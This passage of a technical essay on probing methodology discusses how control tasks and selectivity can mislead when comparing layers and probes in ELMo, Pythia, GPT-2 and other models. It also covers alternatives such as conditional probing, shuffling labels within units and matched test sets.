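1. Word identity is a strong clue to a word's part of speech, especially in combination with other clues.
2. ELMo1 is closer to the input than ELMo2, so a probe may find it easier to recognize words from ELMo1.
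3. A probe on ELMo1 may therefore score higher because it makes more use of word identity.

A table of each word's most frequent tag is already 89.9% accurate, which is good evidence for the first step. The linear probe's control accuracies support the second, because by the earlier formula they correspond to memorizing words that make up 72% of the text for Proj0, 67% for ELMo1 and 60% for ELMo2.

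The third step is plausible but does not follow from the other two. On the 40,117 development tokens, the linear probe gets about 2,400 more random labels right with ELMo1 than with ELMo2, but only about 240 more real tags. Easier access to word identity would explain the whole lead on real tags if it helped with just a small fraction of words, but the experiment does not show that it did.

An older result also suggests that a lower layer can have an advantage that does not come from training. When Zhang and Bowman probed an encoder with random weights for part of speech, its first layer scored 93.7% and its second layer 90.5%. In a similar encoder trained on translation, the two layers scored almost the same, 95.9% and 96.0%, but the first had gained 2.2 points over the random encoder and the second 5.5.

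### What the higher selectivity of ELMo2 shows

The linear probe's selectivity is 5.4 points higher on ELMo2 than on ELMo1. Splitting the difference into its two parts shows where it comes from:

change in selectivity = change in real accuracy − change in control accuracy = −0.6 − (−6.0) = 5.4

The entire gain in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task. Accuracy on the real task is also slightly lower, which reduces the gain. In the comparison with Proj0, lower control accuracy accounts for 10.5 of the 10.8 points. These numbers show that word identity is harder to read from ELMo2, but they are not evidence that part of speech is easier to read from it.

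Suppose someone altered the ELMo1 vectors so that individual words became harder to recognize but part of speech stayed as easy to read. If control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 40% and real accuracy stayed at 97.2%, selectivity would rise from 26.0 to 57.2 points, even though the vectors would contain no more grammatical information than before.

Hewitt and Liang are cautious when comparing ELMo1 with ELMo2. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the result does not confirm the word-identity hypothesis and "merely reopens the question." They are bolder when comparing ELMo2 with Proj0, arguing that probes on ELMo2 have so much less access to word identity that they must rely on something ELMo learned in training. The argument points in the right direction, but "must" is too strong. Even when individual words are hard to tell apart from their vectors, the vectors can still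 contain information that was already in the letter-based vectors, such as an -ly ending, which is often enough to tag a word as an adverb.

The selectivity difference from Proj0 also depends on the probe. It is 10.8 points for the linear probe and 7.2 points for the MLP. Hewitt's post compares the MLP's accuracies (97.1% and 97.0%) but then cites the linear probe's selectivity difference.

The 2019 paper describes probes on ELMo2 as strikingly more selective than those on ELMo1, "consistent across all probes." The bilinear probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 on ELMo1 and 6.2 on ELMo2. The half-point difference is too small to put ELMo1 ahead, but there is clearly no gain for ELMo2. Control accuracy, however, is lower on ELMo2 for all four combinations of task and probe, by between 4.6 and 6.0 points.

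### Giving the probe the word as well

If ELMo1 leads only because it makes words easier to recognize, the lead should disappear once the probe receives the word separately. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tested this. They trained one linear probe on a layer's vector joined to the letter-based word vector, and another on the word vector joined to a string of zeros. The difference in performance measures what the layer adds to the word:

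conditional score = performance(word vector and layer vector) − performance(word vector and zeros)

For comparison, they also calculated the usual baseline score, in which the probe on the layer does not receive the word vector. They measured performance in bits, as how much a linear probe reduces uncertainty about the label. All the data except the sentiment data came from OntoNotes, an annotated English corpus.

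| Property | Usual score, ELMo1 | Usual score, ELMo2 | Conditional score, ELMo1 | Conditional score, ELMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 general tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

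ELMo1's lead over ELMo2 in part of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 with the general tags and to 0.01 with the detailed ones. Easier access to the word seems to explain at least half of the lead, though this estimate is rough because the figures are rounded to two decimals. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that ELMo1 still contains more usable syntactic information than ELMo2, though the difference is much smaller than it had seemed.

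The word-identity hypothesis was largely right about part of speech. But ELMo2 did not turn out to be the better layer in this more direct test, although ranking the layers by selectivity would have put it first by a wide margin. For dependency labels, the lead falls only from 0.18 bits to 0.13, so most of it does not come from recognizing the word.

The same method led to a different conclusion about part of speech in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers. By the usual score, part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. By the conditional score, part-of-speech information that the word vector lacks stays readable much deeper into the network. The decline is in information that was already in the input. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vector did not change the pattern across layers.

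### When accuracy and selectivity rank layers differently

Selectivity helps compare layers mainly because it requires a control accuracy for each one. The table shows what a researcher can conclude from the linguistic task and control task accuracies when the same probe is used on two representations, A and B.

| Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher on A | Lower on A | ELMo1 (A) and Proj0 (B), linear probe | Easier access to word identity does not explain A's lead |
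| Higher on A | Higher on A | ELMo1 (A) and ELMo2 (B), linear probe | Word identity may explain A's lead, and another test is needed |
| About equal | Lower on A | ELMo2 (A) and Proj0 (B), MLP-1 | The probe does as well on A with less access to word identity |

Accuracy and selectivity can rank two layers differently only if the layer with higher accuracy on the real task also has higher accuracy on the control task. When the rankings differ, neither measure shows which layer represents the property better, because both can be affected by how easily the probe recognizes individual words. Easier recognition can raise accuracy on the real task, but it can also lower selectivity by raising control accuracy.

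Selectivity also gives a point of control accuracy the same weight as a point of real accuracy, and there is no good reason for this. With a linear part-of-speech probe, real accuracy differs by at most 0.9 points among the three representations, while control accuracy differs by up to 10.5. Ranking the representations by selectivity is therefore almost the same as ranking them from lowest to highest control accuracy.

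Reporting selectivity alone can also hide a large difference in accuracy. With the bilinear dependency probe, real accuracy is 5.2 points higher on ELMo1 than on ELMo2, but control accuracy is also 4.7 points higher, so the two layers have nearly the same selectivity. A paper that compares layers should therefore report real accuracy and either control accuracy or selectivity, so that readers can work out the third number. It should also use the same random labels for every layer.

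Choosing the best layer after seeing the results is another source of error. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) report each model's highest probe accuracy over all layers and several choices of input, using only 48 sentences. They acknowledge that this selection makes the score optimistic. The highest selectivity among dozens of layers is optimistic for the same reason, particularly when each value comes from a single draw of labels.

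### Layer comparisons in newer models

Selectivity changed a conclusion about layers in *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026). Tikhomirova and Wulff used linear probes to predict 58 properties of English words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them, from every layer of ten transformers. Five were encoders, which use the context on both sides of a word, and five were decoders, such as Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, which use only the context before it.

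For each model and property, one layer has the best score. If these layers were spread evenly through the network, the last fifth would contain 20% of them. The table shows the actual shares.

| Model type | Best layers in the last fifth, by raw score | Best layers in the last fifth, by selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 29.66% | 7.41% |
| Decoders | 0.52% | 0.86% |

The final layers of encoders are an unusually good place to find these properties when judged by raw score, but an unusually poor one when judged by selectivity. The conclusion for decoders is the same by either measure.

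Tikhomirova and Wulff's control works differently, so this is not a case of the word-identity effect. They shuffled the ratings among the words and tested the probe on words it had not seen in training, so memorizing the shuffled ratings would not help it in the test. Their score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On shuffled ratings it was between −0.58 and −0.01, so the probes did worse than guessing the average.

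Selectivity is the raw score minus the shuffled score, so a negative shuffled score raises it. A layer with a raw score of 0.40 and a shuffled score of −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.60, while one with scores of 0.45 and −0.05 has a selectivity of only 0.50. The subtraction thus raises the selectivity of layers where the probe badly overfits random ratings. The final layers of encoders must have dropped from the top ranks because probes overfitted less there than in the layers that now rank above them. That is a weak reason to think the final layers represent word meanings less well, and the raw scores are probably the better guide here.

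In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used the original kind of control task, which assigns one random tag to each word type. They trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven multilingual models and six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. Part-of-speech selectivity was generally low in the early layers, rose through the middle, levelled off in the deeper layers and fell slightly at the end. They take this as evidence that the middle-to-last layers encode syntax better, and they regard selectivity as a more reliable measure of a model's knowledge than accuracy.

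The ELMo results suggest a more cautious reading, because selectivity can be low in the early layers simply because words are easy to recognize there. It can then rise with depth even if the encoding of part of speech does not improve. This may be largely what happens to inflection in BERT Base, where Li and Subramani's linear probe became more selective with depth although its accuracy was above 90% from the start. However, word identity does not necessarily become hard to read in newer models. Wang and colleagues found that linear probes could easily extract it from the Pythia models. Aduah and Meyer plot the raw accuracies separately, and a claim about where these models represent part of speech should rest on both sets of curves.

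## Labels and inputs for which selectivity misleads

Part-of-speech tagging suits control tasks unusually well. Nearly all words in held-out text also appear in the training data, a word's type suggests its tag but does not determine it, and only 45 tags cover tens of thousands of word types. In tasks that lack one of these features, selectivity can be low for a property that the network encodes well, or high for reasons unrelated to memorization.

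### When the word already determines the label

Suppose a probe has to label each of four words with one of two base forms. The control task assigns each word one of these two labels at random.

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | SING |
| walked | WALK | WALK |
| sing | SING | SING |
| sang | SING | WALK |

A probe that recognizes all four words and stores one answer for each scores 100% on both the real task and the control task. Its selectivity is therefore zero, whether the network places "walk" and "walked" side by side or scatters the four words at random.

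In a real corpus, the two scores can differ slightly because some test words are unfamiliar. If 97.1% of test tokens are familiar and there are thousands of possible base forms, a perfect memorizer scores about 97.1% on the control task. Its selectivity is then at most 2.9 points, even if it names every base form correctly.

Li and Subramani's lexeme probes often had selectivity near zero, but not at every layer, so a label that depends only on the word doesn't force selectivity to zero. Selectivity also depends on how many words share each label. Whether a noun refers to a living thing depends almost entirely on the word, yet a linear probe might learn it from a single boundary between two groups of vectors, while random labels would require a lookup table with thousands of entries. Lexemes are a bad case for selectivity because each base form covers only a few word forms, so the table for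 the real labels is nearly as long as the one for random labels.

Holding out word forms gives a clearer answer. A probe trained on "walk", "walked" and "walks" can predict the base form of "walking" only if the vector for "walking" resembles theirs. The resemblance may come from spelling alone, so a probe on the network's input vectors is a useful comparison.

### When the label depends on context and is hard to predict

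Suppose the parent of "dog" is one, two or three words away, each a third of the time. Predicting from the word alone gives 33% accuracy. A probe that partly recovers the distance from the vector is right 70% of the time. In the control task, every "dog" has the same label, so a probe that identifies the word scores 100%. Selectivity is 70 − 100 = −30 points, although the probe is 37 points more accurate on the real task than predicting from the word alone.

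Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity of this kind for two of the 12 properties they probed in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

| Group | Property | Possible labels | Unit with one control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Part of speech | 16 | Word type |
| | Relation to the parent | 30 | Word type |
| | Direction and distance of the parent | 9 | Word type |
| | Depth in the dependency tree | 12 | Word type |
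| Meaning | Named entity (person, organization or place) | 3 | Word type |
| | Category of a noun, such as artifact | 12 | Word type |
| | Category of a verb, such as motion | 9 | Word type |
| Text statistics | Log-probability of a token | Any number | Token |
| | Log-probability given the previous token | Any number | Pair |
| | Association with the previous token | Any number | Pair |
| | Log-probability given the previous two tokens | Any number | Triple |
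| | Association with the token two places back | Any number | Triple |

A token in the last group is a piece of text from the model's vocabulary and may be shorter than a word. For all 12 properties, Wang and colleagues drew control labels at random, in proportion to how often each real label occurs among the tokens, as Hewitt and Liang did. They saved results at 19 checkpoints between training steps 1 and 143,000, most of them about twice as far into training as the one before. For each property, they trained three probes on real labels and three on control labels at every layer and checkpoint, almost 55,000 probes across both models.

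Selectivity for the parent's distance and for tree depth was negative at all 19 checkpoints in both models. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily identify the word, while these two properties depend more on the rest of the sentence. The result is weak evidence about how well the models encode syntax. The untrained ELMo layer's negative selectivity for dependency edges has much the same cause.

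Changes in selectivity can be informative even when its sign is not. Control accuracy hardly changed during training, so selectivity for both properties rose steadily with real accuracy. For example, if real accuracy rises from 40% to 55% while control accuracy stays at 75%, selectivity rises from −35 to −20. The 15-point gain is real, although zero has no special meaning on this scale.

This is why negative values had little effect on the study's main analysis. Wang and colleagues took a property to become readable when its selectivity rose most steeply, and compared that time with the first peak of Concept Energy, their measure of how strongly the training signal concentrates on the directions a probe uses. When they used the steepest rise in raw scores instead, the order of the two events changed for only one of the 12 properties in each model, so subtracting the control score added little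 to this analysis. They still advise caution about the timing where selectivity is negative.

One can test whether a probe uses more than the word's identity by comparing its score with how well the word alone predicts the real label. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in an additional experiment on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Their probe received the vector of the last token before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The control label depended only on that token.

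| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict plural | 66.9% |
| Most frequent real label for the last token | 84.7% |
| Probe, after about 1,000 training steps | 93% |

The lookup table does surprisingly well, probably because of how the sentences were chosen. Each has at least one noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet". When such a noun comes last, a singular noun predicts a plural verb and a plural noun predicts a singular one. The probe's lead of about eight points over the table is evidence that it uses earlier words. A control with random labels would show how easily the probe memorizes last tokens, but not that memorizing them adds 18 points on the real task.

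### When the test data contains new combinations

A control task can assign one random label to each pair or triple of words, but many combinations in the test text will not have occurred in training. If 30% of the test triples occurred in training and the best guess for the others is right 13% of the time, control accuracy can be at most 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.13, or 39.1%. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task then has a selectivity of at least 50.9 points, even if it memorized every triple in the training text.

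For their five text statistics, Wang and colleagues removed all overlap between the training and test types. They considered only tokens, pairs and triples that occurred at least twice, and put 80% of the types in the training set and the other 20% in the test set. The test types are therefore new to the probe, however common they are in ordinary text. They also drew the control labels separately for the two sets, which makes no difference here but would be a serious error if the sets shared types.

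They scored these probes by *R*², on which always guessing the average earns 0. Since the control labels in the test set are unrelated to anything in training, no probe can be expected to score above zero on them. Most will score below zero, because random training labels make their predictions vary for no good reason. If the test labels have variance σ², and the predictions have the right average but vary with variance *v*, the mean squared error is σ² + *v*. This gives

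*R*² = 1 − (σ² + *v*)/σ² = −*v*/σ²

Subtracting this negative number raises selectivity by *v*/σ², the same effect as in Tikhomirova and Wulff's comparison of layers. Control scores for all five statistics were negative throughout training, so selectivity was always higher than the real score. For some statistics it exceeded 1, the *R*² of a probe that reads the property perfectly. The best layer of Pythia-1B had an *R*² of 0.886 for the log-probability of single tokens, so any control score below −0.114 pushes selectivity above 1.

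The size of this bonus depends on the amount of data. When ordinary least squares fits *n* independent random labels from *p* input numbers, its expected *R*² on new data is roughly −*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1). Pythia-410M's vectors have 1,024 numbers. Wang and colleagues had about 4,100 training types for pairs and 30,000 for triples, which would give control scores of about −0.33 and −0.04. They trained their probes step by step with weight decay, on tokens that repeat, so the actual values will differ. By this estimate, though, pairs could gain 0.3 more selectivity than triples without being any easier to read from the vectors.

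The control also misses the memorization that remains possible. Wang and colleagues kept only those test pairs whose two tokens both occurred in training, which left 451 of 1,035 pairs. For triples, they required the last token and the pair before it to be familiar, which left 3,004 of 7,518. A probe may therefore know a good deal about the parts of a combination it has never seen. The log-probability of a token after its predecessor is a sum of two terms:

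log *p*(token | previous token) = log *p*(token) + association between the two tokens

The first term is the same wherever the token occurs, so memorized token frequencies help with new pairs. The association terms exclude this contribution from shorter combinations. The table gives the best *R*² over all layers at the end of training.

| Statistic | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the token | 0.890 | 0.886 |
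| Log-probability given one previous token | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Association with the previous token | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Log-probability given two previous tokens | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Association with the token two places back | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The probes predict log-probability after two tokens well, but they recover little of what the earlier token contributes. Comparing the rows shows this, but a control that assigns a label to each triple can't, because no triple recurs. A control that assigns each current token one random number, and keeps it the same in training and testing, would show how much a probe can do by recognizing that token.

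### When no input occurs twice

Many recent probing studies classify whole questions or prompts, which usually occur only once each. The share *s* of familiar inputs in the test data is then zero, and the ceiling *s* + (1 − *s*)*c* falls to *c*, the accuracy of the best guess. For any probe, selectivity becomes accuracy on the real task minus chance, as it does when every token has its own random label.

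Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used a random-label control on a model that answers questions about images. Between looking at an image and answering, the model produces a series of vectors called latents, which are trained to resemble the relevant part of the image. To test whether the latents contain the answer, they trained five variants of the model and used linear probes to predict the correct letter, A to D, for 191 questions. One probe took a latent as input, and the other took the later vector from which the model produces its answer. For the control, they assigned each question one random letter.

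Zhang and colleagues report selectivity above 25 points for the later vector in all five variants and below 10 points for the latent, and conclude that the high values are not an artifact of the kind of probe. They keep the fixed random labels of the original control task but drop the requirement that labelled items recur. They scored the probes by cross-validation, on questions left out of training, so memorizing the letters assigned to individual questions could never help. The control therefore adds no evidence beyond what cross-validation already provided.

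The control also assigns the four letters at random with equal probability, but the correct answers are 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds. A probe that ignores its input and always answers A therefore scores 37.2% on the real task and about 25% on the control, a selectivity of about 12 points. Drawing the control letters from the distribution of correct answers would largely remove this bias.

Two better baselines in the study are the share of the most frequent letter and a probe on the average vector of the question's tokens. The table shows how far the probe on the later vector exceeds each.

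| Variant | Probe accuracy | Points above 25% | Points above always answering A | Points above the question probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 44.1 | 31.9 | 14.7 |
| Noise added during training | 66.0% | 41.0 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| Latent training stopped partway | 64.9% | 39.9 | 27.7 | 2.7 |
| Latents in two stages | 50.2% | 25.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Latents in three stages | 48.7% | 23.7 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

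The later vector clearly contains information about the answer, but so do the vectors of the question. Some of that information may come from the image, if the model processes the image before the question. Selectivity is over 25 points, but it doesn't measure how much the later vector adds to the question vectors. In three of the five variants, the later vector adds less than five points, which is within the uncertainty of a test with 191 questions.

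For the latents, comparison with always answering A supports the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues better than selectivity does. Four of the five probes on latents scored between 32.5% and 35.6%, below the 37.2% from always answering A. The exception, the variant with added noise, scored 41.9%. Its selectivity is below 10 points only if the control probe scored above 31.9%, about seven points over chance. The sampling error for 191 questions is about three points, so a single draw of random letters can produce such a score only occasionally.

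Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied a related control to small networks that process sequences of symbols. At each position, the network has to track a running state: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, how deeply the current bracket is nested, or the combined result of a series of permutations. Jiang assigned one input's whole sequence of correct states to another input, and repeated this with ten shuffles and three trained models.

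At every layer, control accuracy matched the accuracy of guessing from position alone. The table lists this baseline for each task, along with the selectivity a perfect probe would have.

| Task | Possible states | Control baseline | Selectivity of a flawless probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0 |
| Bracket depth | 11 | 24.2% | 75.8 |
| Permutations | 6 | 17.7% | 82.3 |

Each state keeps its position when a sequence of states is moved to another input, so the control measures how much knowing the position helps a probe predict the state. It helps considerably for bracket depth, where guessing evenly among 11 states would be right only 9.1% of the time. The control does not compare probes by how much they can memorize. Selectivity also cannot be compared across the tasks, because a probe that reads the state perfectly has a selectivity of 50 points in one task and 82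 in another.

### Controls built around positions in a chain of reasoning

Even when every input is unique, some feature of the inputs usually repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* bases its controls on one such feature, a token's position in a model's written reasoning. The experiment uses 9,120 questions from 25 tasks and two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each vector from a chain of reasoning replaces the last vector of a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. The vector is labeled recovering if the model then answers correctly and failed otherwise. A linear probe has to predict this label from the vector.

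All vectors from one question stay together in either training or testing, so the probe never sees a test question beforehand. But nearly every chain has a tenth token and a fiftieth token, and early vectors recover the answer more often than late ones. A probe could score well by working out the position and predicting the success rate there. The paper uses two controls to check for this:

- **One random label per position.** Every vector at position 50 of a task has the same label, whichever question it comes from. This is the original control task with positions in place of word types.
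- **Real labels shuffled within a position.** If 30% of the vectors at position 50 are recovering, 30% still have that label afterwards, but which ones is random. The probe can only learn how the success rate varies with position.

Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows averages over the 25 tasks for one layer of each model.

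| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within position | Selectivity, random | Selectivity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The probes can memorize random labels for positions to some extent. Position contributes little to the real score on average, but its contribution varies widely between tasks. In multistep arithmetic, LLaMA's probe scored 0.879 on real labels, 0.747 on random ones and 0.699 on shuffled ones, so position alone accounts for much of its success. In a task about judging causes, Qwen's selectivity was −0.021 by one control and 0.042 by the other. Neither value is informative, because the real score of 0.524 was barely above chance.

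Positive selectivity for the shuffled control rules out position as the whole explanation. However, some kinds of question may be easy to recover from almost any vector, and a probe could learn to recognize those kinds. Shuffling the labels within each question would test this, because each question would keep its success rate but its labels would no longer depend on the differences between its vectors.

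The paper also tests whether a probe trained on one task works on another. It drops the random labels for this test because a random label for position 50 in arithmetic is unrelated to the label for position 50 in a task about dates, so the control probe would fail by construction. The shuffled control is still meaningful because success rates can follow similar patterns in different tasks. On other tasks, the shuffled control averaged 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes, so position explains little of what carries over between tasks.

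### Shuffling within words, matching examples and labelling pairs

Shuffling real labels within a repeating unit would also help with dependency distance and depth. A researcher would shuffle the real labels among all occurrences of "dog", separately in the training and test sets, and do the same for every other word. In the earlier example, the control probe could then do no better than 33%, and the real probe's 70% would give a difference of +37 points instead of −30. Words that occur only once in a set keep their real label, so both scores should exclude them. The difference measures what the probe gains over the word alone, but the probe could still be using memorized words to interpret a distinction that the network did make, as in Hewitt's toy language.

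Another option is to choose test examples for which the repeating clue is useless. Jiang did this for sequences with two types of bracket, where the probe must name the type of the innermost bracket that is still open. Predicting the type from position and the current symbol gave about 50% accuracy, which is chance, but predicting it from counts of the symbols so far gave 75.5%. Jiang therefore built a test set from examples matched on these counts and on the last four symbols, so that predictions from either clue were right exactly half the time.

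In the third of four layers, probes scored 96.1% on this set when the transformer was trained to predict the innermost bracket and 54.3% when it was trained to predict only the nesting depth. Symbol counts cannot explain this difference, and the comparison needs no random labels.

For relations between two words, such as subject and verb, the choice of unit for the random labels is less obvious. Hernandez and Andreas assigned one random relation to each pair of word types and found 40% control accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines pairs that the probe failed to memorize with pairs that never occurred in training. Assigning one random relation to each dependent word would give labeled items that recur far more often. It would also test for an obvious shortcut, which is to predict the relation from the dependent word alone, since "the" has the same relation to its parent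 almost everywhere. Using both controls would separate what a probe can memorize about single words from what it can memorize about pairs.

### A test for choosing the repeating unit

A researcher can choose the unit before training any probe, using only the labelled data.

1. List what might occur in both training and test examples, such as the word, the last word, a pair of words, the position or the wording of a prompt template.
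2. For each candidate, calculate *s*, the share of test examples whose unit also occurs in training. Memorizing random labels can raise control accuracy from *c* to at most *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, a range of *s*(1 − *c*). If this range is close to zero, the control cannot detect memorization.
3. Build a lookup table of the most frequent real label for each unit, and compare its test accuracy with always guessing the most frequent label overall. A clear gain means that memorizing this unit helps on the real task.
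4. If there is no gain, check whether the mix of real labels differs between units. In Hewitt's toy language, looking up the word is no better than always guessing Q, but one word is never an S and the other is never an R, so memorizing them still helps in combination with the network's symbol.
5. Use a unit that recurs often and carries information about the real label. Give each unit a random label to compare how much different probes can memorize. Shuffle the real labels within units to find out whether a probe reads more than the unit.

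In the agreement experiment, the whole text before the verb fails at step 2 because Wang and colleagues never put the same text in both sets. The last token passes step 3 with a gain of 17.8 points. If several units pass, each needs its own control, because a probe that cannot use position may still use the word.

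## Whether the probe alone learns the random labels

Accuracy on a control task depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself," which is right about the labels, since they are random and no network could have learned them in advance. But the probe also has to recognize words, and it relies on the representation for that.

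### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the claim has four steps:

1. The researcher draws the labels at random, without regard to the network.
2. The network therefore cannot have learned which label belongs to which word.
3. To predict the labels, a probe only needs to know which label belongs to which word.
4. Control accuracy is therefore the probe's own achievement.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. The mistake is in step 3, because the probe receives a vector instead of the word and has to identify the word first:

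vector → word type → label

The second arrow is the lookup table. The first depends on how the network has arranged its vectors.

Changing only the representation could greatly change how accurately the same probe design predicts the same random labels. If a network gave every word the same vector, no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, which would be right about 13% of the time in the earlier illustration. If the vectors were one-hot codes, a linear probe of rank 2 could reach the ceiling of about 97.5%.

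### Three methods on a trained and an untrained GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem when they tested a new way to probe GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. They have GPT-2 itself predict the label instead of training a classifier on its vectors. The input is a sentence, a separator, the word to be labeled and an end marker. GPT-2 then predicts the next token from candidates that include one new symbol for each label.

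Instructions written in ordinary words worked poorly in preliminary tests, so Li and colleagues put a trained prefix in front of the input. For part of speech, the prefix consists of 200 artificial tokens. Training adjusts their vectors while GPT-2's own weights stay frozen. The researchers compared this method with a linear probe (logistic regression) on the last layer and an MLP probe with 512 hidden units on a weighted mixture of all 12 layers. They trained all three for one pass through the data.

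Li and colleagues first ran all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about grammar, so a method that adds little knowledge of its own should do badly on it. They then ran a control task that assigned one random tag to each distinct word. The table gives part-of-speech accuracies in percent.

| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
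|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| Always the most frequent label | 12.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.58 |

On the random network, prompting was barely better than always guessing the most frequent tag, while the MLP tagged nearly half the words correctly. Four other tasks gave similar results. For named entities, semantic roles and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), prompting on the random network scored exactly the same as always guessing the most frequent label. On the trained network, prompting was the most accurate method in all five tasks. By this test, prompting is the most selective method and the MLP the least.

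The control task reverses prompting's ranking. On the trained network, prompting is the least selective, at 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression.

To explain the contradiction, Li and colleagues questioned the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, a method should learn the random labels equally well from any network. But when they replaced the trained GPT-2 with the random one, control accuracy fell by 66.8 points for prompting, 23.9 for the MLP and 13.0 for logistic regression. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

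This is strong evidence against step 3, especially for the two ordinary probes, whose design and labels stayed the same. The random network's vectors still contain information about the words. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different inputs almost surely produce different vectors even before training, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions of their proof. But recovering a word can take a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm is given the preceding words, then runs the network on candidate words one by one to find the one that reproduces the vector. A probe cannot do this because it has no access to the network's weights.

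Training does not always make words easier to recognize. In the ELMo experiments, the linear probe's accuracy on the control task was higher with the untrained layer than with either trained layer, perhaps because the untrained layer started from trained word vectors.

### What the two tests say about prompting

Prompting's failure on the random network is weaker evidence of selectivity than it looks. A prefix works by steering the network's computations, and a random network has no useful computations to steer, so prompting fails there regardless of its capacity to learn. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and say the question needs further study. They also acknowledge that the prefix contains trained parameters and can learn part of the task.

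On the control task, prompting a trained GPT-2 predicted 74.48% of the random labels correctly, more than either probe. A method that can learn arbitrary labels this well could also memorize words' real tags. The random-network test cannot detect this ability, because the prefix can memorize labels only with a trained network.

The selectivity scores are also flawed because a method can score above zero without using any information from the network. Always guessing the most frequent label gives a selectivity of 6.0 points, because that label covers 12.58% of the tokens in the real task but only 6.58% in the control task. This difference probably arises because Li and colleagues drew all the control tags with equal probability. On the random GPT-2, prompting has the highest selectivity of the three methods, 5.48 points, essentially because of this difference in label frequency.

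The comparison between the two probes is also confounded, because the MLP takes a mixture of all layers as input and the logistic regression takes only the last one. Words are often harder to recognize in higher layers, so some of the MLP's 20.8-point lead in control accuracy may come from its inputs rather than its hidden units.

### The reply available from the 2019 paper

Hewitt and Liang already answer this criticism in their paper. They say that a probe must identify each word from its vector, and describe control tasks as a measure of how well a probe can decode a random function from a given representation. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their abilities. Their comparison of ELMo's layers also relies on control accuracy changing with the representation while the probe stays the same.

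On this reading, "learned by the probe itself" refers only to the lookup table, and the claim is true. Selectivity then depends on both the probe and the representation. If researchers keep the representation fixed, differences in control accuracy reflect the probes, and if they keep the probe fixed, the differences reflect how easily it can recognize words in each representation. When both change, the cause of a difference is unclear. This happens with prompting, because the prefix changes the vectors that the network computes.

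Later papers often repeat the slogan without its qualification. *Cosine Misleads*, a study of models that answer questions about images, attributes any above-chance control accuracy to "probe capacity rather than property-presence in the representation." The vectors cannot contain the random labels, but a probe needs more than capacity to predict them. Li and Subramani interpret higher selectivity as a sign that a classifier extracts true linguistic information instead of memorizing, but selectivity can also rise because words have become harder to recognize. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* more carefully describes control accuracy as a baseline for how well random patterns can be extracted from the representation.

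### The case for always using the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that a probe's purpose is to estimate the mutual information between the vectors and the tags, so the most accurate probe is always the best one.

Cross-entropy measures how well a probe's probabilities match the correct answers. The loss on a word is one bit if the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 1/2, and two bits if the probability is 1/4. The cross-entropy is the average loss over all words. A confident and correct probe has a cross-entropy close to zero.

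Part of this cost is unavoidable, because the vector may leave some real uncertainty about the tag. The rest comes from the probe's own errors, and its size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Suppose that words with a certain vector are nouns 75% of the time and verbs 25% of the time. The unavoidable uncertainty is 0.81 bits. A probe that assigns 50% to each tag has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so its KL divergence is 0.19 bits. In general,

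cross-entropy = H(*T*|*R*) + KL

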